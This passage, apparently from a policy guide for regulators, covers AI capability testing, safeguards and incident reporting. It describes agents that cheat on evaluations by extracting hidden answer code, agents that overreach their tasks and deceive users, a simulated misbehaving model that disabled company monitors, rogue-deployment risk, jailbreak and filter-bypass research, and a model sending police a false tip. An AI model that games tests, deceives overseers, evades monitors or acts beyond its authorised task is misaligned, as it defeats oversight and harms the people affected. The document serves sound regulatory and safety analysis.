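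The other faults were less obvious. Three older models used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages and often declared a task impossible, asked for help or told the user what to do. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to "high". AISI couldn't tell how many more tasks the models would have solved without these problems. It recommends that testers look for faults in their own results, check them by more than one method and publish what they find.

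Checking is fairly cheap. AISI paid about £30 to have a model search 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement. Checking all 6,390 at that price would cost about £2,100. AISI has also released two free tools for reviewing transcripts, Inspect Scout and Transect. A regulator that receives a result from a developer should ask for the transcripts, or at least ask how many staff reviewed and what they found.

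Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, as O’Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness*.

Even a well-run test can understate what AI can do if it used an old model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined academic papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. It used an AI model to search 112,303 results for papers that tested language models, and found 18,574, on subjects including medicine, law, coding and education. For the 12,668 papers with enough information, it compared the most capable model tested with the best one publicly available at the time. The comparison used Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks and scores GPT-5 at 150.

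The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the frontier, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers did not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. When they assumed a full year instead, the gap fell to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, it was 3.52 points, but those papers may be more careful in other ways, so their figure may not apply to the rest. An analyst can safely say that academic tests tend to lag behind the frontier, but the 10-point figure needs the caveat about test dates.

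Many papers also left out the settings that a reader would need to interpret the score. Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse the full text of about a quarter of the papers:

| Information | Share of relevant full-text papers that reported it |
| --- | --- |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.2% |

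Despite these gaps, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. If an abstract concludes that AI cannot diagnose a disease, an analyst should find out which model the researchers used and limit the claim to that model. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so the conclusion may still be true of newer models.

### A checklist, applied to GPT-5.6 Sol

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting standard for academic papers. The items include the model version, test date, reasoning settings, tools and number of runs. A regulator also needs to know about safeguards, transcript review, funding and editing rights, because many of the results it receives come from developers or from testers who depend on developers for access.

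The table applies this kind of checklist to METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June (METR, 2026). The last column uses METR's public summary.

| Item | What the analyst should record | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | The exact identifier | OpenAI supplied the final version and a "railfree" one; unclear which produced the scores |
| Date | When the test took place | Publication date only |
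| Token budget | The limit per attempt, and how the tester counts tokens | Missing |
| Scaffold | Its name and version, and the tools it provides | METR's ReAct scaffold; no further details |
| Safeguards | On or off during the scored runs | Unclear, for the same reason as the version |
| Attempts | The number per task, and whether the score is an average or the best | Missing; METR's usual number is six |
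| Transcript review | Who looked for cheating and refusals, and how they scored them | METR looked for cheating and scored it in three ways |
| Who paid | Money, and also free access or tokens | OpenAI supplied access; no information on payment |
| Who could edit | Any right to approve, redact or withdraw | OpenAI had to review and approve the text |

Some of these items need more than a word or two. Epoch AI, for example, allows 2 million new tokens per attempt on SWE-bench Verified, plus another 20 million that the system has already processed and stored. A tester who reported only the total of 22 million would seem to have used 11 times the budget. The safeguards entry may also need explaining. In one 2026 exercise, AISI had the developers' filters switched off and gave agents internet access, a combination that ordinary customers don't get.

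Transcript review made the biggest difference to the GPT-5.6 Sol result. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on this scaffold. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR usually does, gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same runs as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because almost no evidence remained on some of the longest tasks. Only five of METR's tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a few disputed runs can change the estimate greatly.

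METR did not consider any of the three figures reliable, so an analyst should not choose one for a trend line. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others on software and research tasks. That conclusion is plausible, but it relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend. A briefing should therefore describe it as weaker evidence than an independent measurement.

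OpenAI's review of METR's evaluation is another reason for caution. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, although METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review. METR itself warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR has also said that AI companies supply it with access and tokens, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

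METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could redact their own non-public information or withdraw without public notice. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. An analyst who asked only whether the companies could approve the text would have missed these other forms of influence.

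A fair entry for GPT-5.6 Sol would report that METR could not measure its time horizon reliably, give all three estimates and explain how METR handled cheating in each, and mention OpenAI's right of review. It would also list the cheating as a separate finding. Before using the result in a decision, the regulator should ask METR or OpenAI for the token budget, the number of attempts and the version that produced the scores.

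## Judging whether safeguards are keeping pace

A reliable capability score shows what a model can do for somebody who gets past its safeguards, but the risk also depends on how hard that is. In autumn 2026 SecureBio tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. One task was to evade the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. The version without biological safeguards refused nothing and scored 69.8%, while the version with the safeguards that customers would face refused every request. An official who saw only one of these results could overestimate or underestimate the risk.

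SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also covers a version with the outside filters switched off and the model's own trained refusals left in place. Without the filters, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request, but the new one refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused 100% before releasing the model on 17 November. Customers would have seen no difference, because the filters blocked the task throughout. But if someone had bypassed the filters on the earlier version, the model would have refused almost none of these requests.

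An analyst should therefore track mitigations as a separate series, with a dated entry whenever somebody tests a safeguard or a developer changes one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to connect this series to the capability results. A developer chooses a key risk indicator, which measures danger, and a key control indicator, which measures how well a mitigation works. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator has to meet a threshold too. A regulator might decide, for example, that once a model can finish a 20-hour network attack, its filters must withstand 100 hours of expert effort. Filters that last only 30 hours have then fallen behind, even if they are much better than last year's.

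Each kind of mitigation needs its own evidence:

| Mitigation | Evidence that it works | Signs that it has stopped working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards in the model, such as trained refusals | The model refuses harmful requests with the filters off | It refuses fewer of the same requests after an update |
| Filters around the model | Experts need many hours to get past them, and harmless requests still go through | A bypass that works on many kinds of request; a falling block rate |
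| Restricted access | Checks on who holds accounts and how they use them | Use by outsiders; an equally capable model or tool that anyone can get |
| Security of the weights | Skilled testers, hired to steal the weights, fail | A stolen copy; an unexplained transfer of data |
| Withholding release | Records of who uses the model inside the company, and for what | Wider internal use without new checks; a rival releases an equivalent |

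Outsiders will probably find the security of model weights hardest to judge. A year without a known theft may mean that security is good, or that nobody noticed a theft.

### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

For its December 2025 Trends Report, AISI measured how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests. They had found one for every system they had tested, so the time taken was more informative than whether they succeeded. On one leading model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that got the model to answer biological misuse requests. On another, released six months later, achieving the same result required a new technique and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

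This is good evidence that developers can make jailbreaking much harder, but the comparison covers only two systems, so it doesn't give a growth rate. Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI usually found it much easier to get answers to other kinds of harmful request, and basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some very recent models. The times also show only how long it took to get a model to comply, not whether its answers were correct or whether a novice could use them. AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop such an attack.

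An analyst can't infer the strength of a new model's safeguards from its capability, or from the safeguards of another company's model. When AISI compared models' scores on a general science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). The developer's investment in defences seemed to matter much more.

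Measurements of how long experts take to defeat a safeguard can also become misleading as they age. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do part of the expert's work, a safeguard that took seven hours to defeat in 2025 may now take much less time. Testers should repeat the measurement when a new attack appears, just as they retest capability when a new scaffold appears.

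### Changes after release

Developers keep adjusting safeguards after a model's release, often without changing its name. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a public series of test results that can reveal these changes. BioTIER is a set of 542 biology prompts written by specialists. One score is the share of hazardous prompts that a model refuses, and another is the share of harmless or borderline prompts that it answers. A regulator needs both, because a filter that blocked every biology prompt would score perfectly on the first.

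In the week to 5 November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused about 99% of the hazardous ones. This helped biologists with little apparent loss of safety. Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month. It already answered nearly all the harmless prompts, so users gained very little from the change. SecureBio traced both shifts to blocks by the systems around the models. A regulator that relied on the release-day system card would have missed them.

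### Fable 5 and the repair of a hosted model

Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the company lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release. In June 2026 it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that filters check each request and pass those about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filters also pass on requests suspected of being part of distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers to copy some of its abilities without stealing the weights. In early use, fewer than 5% of sessions switched to the weaker model.

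Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. The 1,000 hours aren't directly comparable with AISI's seven hours, because the bounty total combines the work of many people whose skill may vary widely. AISI's brief test may be the more worrying result, although Anthropic expected that any remaining jailbreak would be slow and costly to use.

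Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

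Even if a filter blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps all traffic for 30 days so it can look for attacks spread over many requests. The new filter blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one.

The bypass may not have added much risk. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task they work on, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily people can find the technique. Regulators could sensibly use this scale in their records, but a developer has an interest in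 scoring its own failures leniently. CAISI tested the old and new filters and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the filters also kept several independent testers from fully evaluating Fable 5 by blocking some prompts or passing them to Opus 4.8. A regulator needs access to an unfiltered version for the capability series and to the customers' version for the safeguard series.

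### Restricted access and rebuilt tools

Restricting a model to trusted users gives defenders time. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of an ability and attackers being able to use it. The buffer was only about three months for The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, measured from Mythos Preview to the open-weight Kimi K3.

Biologists use the same approach for specialised tools, such as models that design proteins. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends tiering access by how risky a tool is. But managed access works only if outsiders can't easily build the tool themselves. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and SecureBio, tested whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from a published description. Each agent received training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor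 and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool, but no internet access. A score of 100% means the rebuilt tool matched the original on one chosen measure.

| Tool | Purpose | Average scores of four agents, given the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An unnamed closed tool | Designs molecules | 99.2% to 100.7% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | Finds protein sequences that fit a given shape | 76.7% to 109.5% | $19.22 |
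| RFdiffusion3 | Generates protein structures | No clear reproduction | $31.24 |

The best agent on ProteinMPNN, Claude Opus 5, also beat the tool's original training code, which reached 89% under the same time limit. Hiding the details of the method gave little protection. The four agents still averaged 84.5% on ProteinMPNN when given only the abstract, compared with 92.2% when given the full paper.

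On RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to score about 100%, but it had returned known protein structures from a lookup table. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% at best, and its structures didn't match the range found in nature. These failures don't show that the tool is safe from copying, because its original training code scored zero when given the same 12 hours. An agent with a larger budget might do better.

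The study gives a regulator reason to doubt that keeping code secret will protect a simple tool, but it doesn't show that agents can rebuild any restricted tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues tested only part of what each tool does. The agents may also have remembered some of the published code, since an automated reviewer found signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN. The researchers also supplied the training data, which an outsider would have to find. If a tool was trained on private data, restricting access to that data may protect the tool better than keeping its method secret.

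### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could repair Fable 5 because users reach it through hosted services, where every request passes through the company's filters. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't make people stop using copies they have already downloaded.

Developers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from Oxford, EleutherAI and AISI trained language models without text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, whereas safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. AISI described filtering as more than ten times as effective as those safeguards.

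Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested data filtering on models that learn from protein sequences. The team, which included AISI researchers, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. The effect of filtering was largely limited to viral proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

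The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing data. Even for the largest model, restoring its performance took at most 2.4 × 10^19 operations, or about $80 of computing time. That is about 0.4% of the compute originally used to train the model on 315 billion tokens, which was about 5.7 × 10^21 operations by the 6 × N × D rule. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 with a suitable dataset, so filtering can be cheap to undo even when it is far more durable than other safeguards.

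The cost rose with model size, so filtering might hold up better in much larger models. The $80 figure excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, though most of the relevant protein data is public. The tests measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and the team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. The finding still matters because developers have sometimes used filtering to justify releasing weights, as AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes. A regulator that hears this argument should ask what restoring the missing ability would cost and who has the data.

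GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering is not enough now that agents can do the retraining, and recommends giving powerful biological models only to verified users. This recommendation seems right for new models, but it does nothing about weights that are already public. For those, a regulator can only help others prepare, for instance by warning DNA synthesis companies.

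### Models that developers hold back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), by Reuters, mentions more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

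The decision is evidence that a failed safety test can stop a commercial release, but it doesn't show whether the tests catch every model that should fail. Staff may still be able to use the shelved model, and a thief could still copy it. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a regulator had good reason to ask how the model's behaviour had changed and whether OpenAI had applied the same tests and pass mark.

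### What developers promise in advance

Developers set out such standards in safety frameworks, which explain how they will identify and control severe risks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The last column below shows what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

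| Area | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks with mitigations | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

A typical company could triple its score by copying commitments that its competitors have already made. Mitigations for loss of control were especially weak, and companies usually described research directions instead of the specific measures the criteria called for. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, so an outsider can't tell whether a company has broken its promise.

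The scores are based on companies' documents, not their practice, so a company that ignores its detailed framework could outscore a careful company with a short one. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that considers broader evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The criteria also give companies credit for setting a threshold, even one too high to be useful. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed.

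A regulator can still use the frameworks as a list of promises to check. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a system card.

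## Collecting incident reports: what must be reported, to whom and when

Tests find only the failures that somebody thought to look for, so regulators also need reports of what goes wrong in practice. Until recently, few regulators could require them. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found only two jurisdictions, China and the EU, that required such reports as of July 2025. China's rules mostly concern unlawful content, which providers must remove and report. Companies had not filled the gap themselves. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none.

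California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws. California's already applies. New York will enforce its law from 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, and the Illinois act takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which covers all three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

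| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| To whom | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
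| What counts | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Usual deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate rule in Article 55 | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same as California | Same as California |
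| Follow-up | Updates every four weeks and a final report, under the Code | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Regular public report | None in Article 55 | Yearly anonymised totals, from 2027 | Yearly anonymised totals, from 2028 | Yearly anonymised totals, from 2029 |

### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act obliges providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. The definition is in Article 3(49), which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

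- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that many of these terms are vague or undefined in the Act. The Act also sets no time limit for "without undue delay", but Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice sets deadlines for signatories. They must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If a developer files its first report on 1 March and resolves the incident on 20 May, it must send updates on 29 March and 26 April and file a final report by 19 July.

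Signatories also have to search for incidents in press coverage, research papers and public databases, and give users and other companies a way to report problems to them. They must keep the records for at least five years. The Commission has published a template for reports about general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. Article 73 sets a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, so an analyst who finds a form for "serious incidents" should check which duty it is for.

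### Critical safety incidents in three states

California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same list. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* names four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert help with a CBRN weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.
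- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

The deadlines differ more than the definitions. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same test. Suppose an engineer finds alarming logs on 3 March, and the company's lawyers confirm on 10 March that the event qualifies. If the logs were enough for a reasonable belief, the New York and Illinois reports would be due by 6 March.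 California's would be due by 18 March, or by 25 March if the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when the lawyers confirmed it.

None of these deadlines limits how long an incident can go unnoticed. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Even a deadline of one hour after detection would have removed only a small part of the delay. An incident record should therefore have separate dates for the event, its detection and the notification.

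The penalties are small for companies of this size. California caps civil penalties at $1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, while New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York's penalty clause names only large developers, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

State officials will learn little from a report that meets only the minimum requirements. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. An EU signatory must describe the chain of events, the model's part in it, the people affected, the corrective measures and the root cause. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticises the state laws for not specifying what investigation must follow a report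 or what evidence a developer must keep. A California official might therefore know that a safeguard had failed but be unable to judge whether other models have the same fault.

### Events that the definitions miss

In October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance for developers that train or test advanced AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits on the task or measures for human oversight. The definition is based on the agent's behaviour rather than the harm, so an incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. In one case, an Anthropic model that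 was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form found the real one online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer considers this close to a control incident, though it injured nobody.

An event is not a control incident if an attacker directed the agent's actions. The guidance has a separate category for near misses, which created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The guidance is voluntary. The White House has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but in mid-October it had only just put an official in charge of designing the process.

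The four hypothetical events below show how much the definitions differ. The answers assume each law covers the model, and a court might disagree with some of the answers.

| Event | EU serious incident | State critical safety incident | Federal control incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A thief copies a model's weights and has not yet used them | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach | No, because nobody is injured | No, because a person did it |
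| An agent goes beyond its instructions and deletes a hospital's backups, which staff restore in time | Doubtful, because the disruption was reversible | No | Yes, if the action was significant |
| A criminal uses a model's advice to poison ten people, who survive | Yes, if the model's help contributed | No, because too few people are hurt | No, because a user directed it |
| A model secretly switches off its developer's monitoring during ordinary work | Unclear, because none of the four listed harms has occurred | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes |

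The theft is reportable in the EU only because the Commission has stretched the definition in Article 3(49). LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that legislators wrote the article for AI systems with a specific purpose, before they added rules on general-purpose models. "Property" there seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude most cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines therefore add serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including a model copying out its own weights, and the Code has a similar rule. LawAI finds this reading convincing, and it fits the purpose of the reporting duty, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

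Neither the EU definition nor the state laws clearly cover near misses. This is a serious omission for a monitoring service, because a near miss may be the only warning before an accident. If an agent fails to reach a power company's network only because an engineer happens to be watching, the regulator should want to know even though nothing was damaged.

The states sensibly exclude from reporting any deception in tests designed to provoke it, since developers would otherwise have to report every successful test. But if a test causes real harm, LawAI argues that EU providers still have to report it, even if they deliberately lowered the model's safeguards for the test. The argument is less certain for unreleased models, which the Act may not cover, and the agent incidents of summer 2026 made that question urgent.

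New York and Illinois also use California's threshold of 10^26 operations. California and Illinois encourage reports about models below the threshold but do not require them. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) consider this dangerous because of what people can now do with open models. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads between computers) that adapted its strategy as it spread. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer might have no record of it. Matias and Zhang therefore call for reporting that does not depend on developers.

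### Public databases of incidents

All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so a contractor writing briefings for a regulator cannot count on seeing them. Officials can share the reports with some others. California, for example, may pass them to the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but LawAI notes that it may not pass them to other developers exposed to the same failure. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. For now, most analysts have to rely on public collections of incidents.

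The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, mostly links to news stories, and its editors group reports of the same event under one incident. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and classify incidents in news coverage. Editors can spot duplicates and misleading headlines more reliably than software, but they can read far less news. The European Commission wants its rules on reporting incidents with high-risk systems to align with the OECD's monitor and common reporting framework.

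MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its reports from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify each one in five ways, including the severity of the harm, its cause and the type of risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. It measured agreement on severity with a score that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The two experts scored only 0.31 against each other. They agreed more on the risk levels in the EU AI Act, at 0.56, but four of the models initially agreed with the experts' joint answer on those levels less often than chance would predict.

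After the researchers rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts at least as closely as the experts agreed with each other on all five classifications. But they tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents that they used for the final score, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new cases. They plan to check future versions on a separate set. Until then, a regulator can use the tracker to find similar incidents, but should not treat a small rise in average severity as a real change, because two experts reading the same reports could easily disagree by that much.

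### METR's Frontier Risk Report and its 44 incidents

News stories rarely cover what agents do inside AI companies, so METR's Frontier Risk Report tried to examine this directly. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, four companies each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored them. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have kept it going if the company had made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

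METR publishes the incidents it collected for the report, and those it has added since, in a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The catalogue contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR took 18 from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. The catalogue leaves out incidents from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

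METR rates each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the cases within each tier. Seven of the cases come from Opus 4.7's own system card, so a human should check those rankings before anyone relies on them.

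In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five of the 44 it took active steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR believes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That conclusion applies only to cases that somebody found, and METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR acknowledges that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

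The catalogue is useful for learning how agents misbehave, but an analyst should not use it to rank companies. Of the 24 cases from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from one OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have had more incidents, or it may have described more of them in enough detail for METR to include. A company that published nothing would have no cases in this group, however many incidents it had.

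### Why counts of press reports give no rate

Press-based databases have the same problem on a larger scale. A rate of harm is the number of harmful events divided by the number of uses, and nobody outside the companies has a reliable count of uses. The number of articles depends on several other things as well:

articles = uses × harmful events per use × share of events covered × articles per covered event

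Any of these can change without the others. Suppose people give agents 100 million tasks in one year and 320 million in the next. Agents become half as likely to cause an incident on each task, while journalists become slightly more interested in agents and write an average of five articles about each incident they cover.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 100 million | 320 million | +220% |
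| Harmful events per million tasks | 10 | 5 | −50% |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 1,600 | +60% |
| Share covered by the press | 4% | 5% | +25% |
| Events covered | 40 | 80 | +100% |
| Articles | 200 | 400 | +100% |

The number of reports doubles even though the rate of harm has halved. Merging duplicate articles doesn't correct this, because the number of covered events doubles too. Merging is still worthwhile because one dramatic event with 100 articles could otherwise look like a trend.

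An official who learned only that the rate had fallen would also not know that 600 more people or organisations suffered harm in the second year. Officials need the rate to judge whether each task has become safer, and the total to estimate how much help victims and emergency services may need. An analyst cannot work out either figure without knowing the number of tasks and the share of events that the press covers.

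Official incident totals are hard to interpret on their own. If California's first annual report contains no critical safety incidents, agents may have been safe, developers may have missed incidents, or the incidents may not have injured anyone. The regulator should ask developers how many tasks their agents performed and how they looked for incidents, and read the total alongside those answers.

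### How wide should reporting be?

The best argument for wider reporting is that disasters are rare, so regulators who hear only about deaths and billion-dollar losses may have just one or two cases to learn from. Near misses are more common, and reports of them can show which safeguards keep failing and which usually stop the agent in time. Aviation regulators have learned from such reports for decades. Wei and Heim also count events that could have caused harm as incidents, a definition that suits a monitoring service better than the one in the state laws.

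Too many reports could overwhelm regulators, though. If every attempt to cheat counted as a near miss, AISI's 475 test runs of GPT-5.4 would have produced 67 reports. If ten developers each filed 50 reports a week and an official needed an hour to read each one, the reading would occupy more than 12 full-time staff. The AI Office's safety unit has just over 40. Language models could sort the reports, but MIT's results suggest that officials would need to check the sorting carefully.

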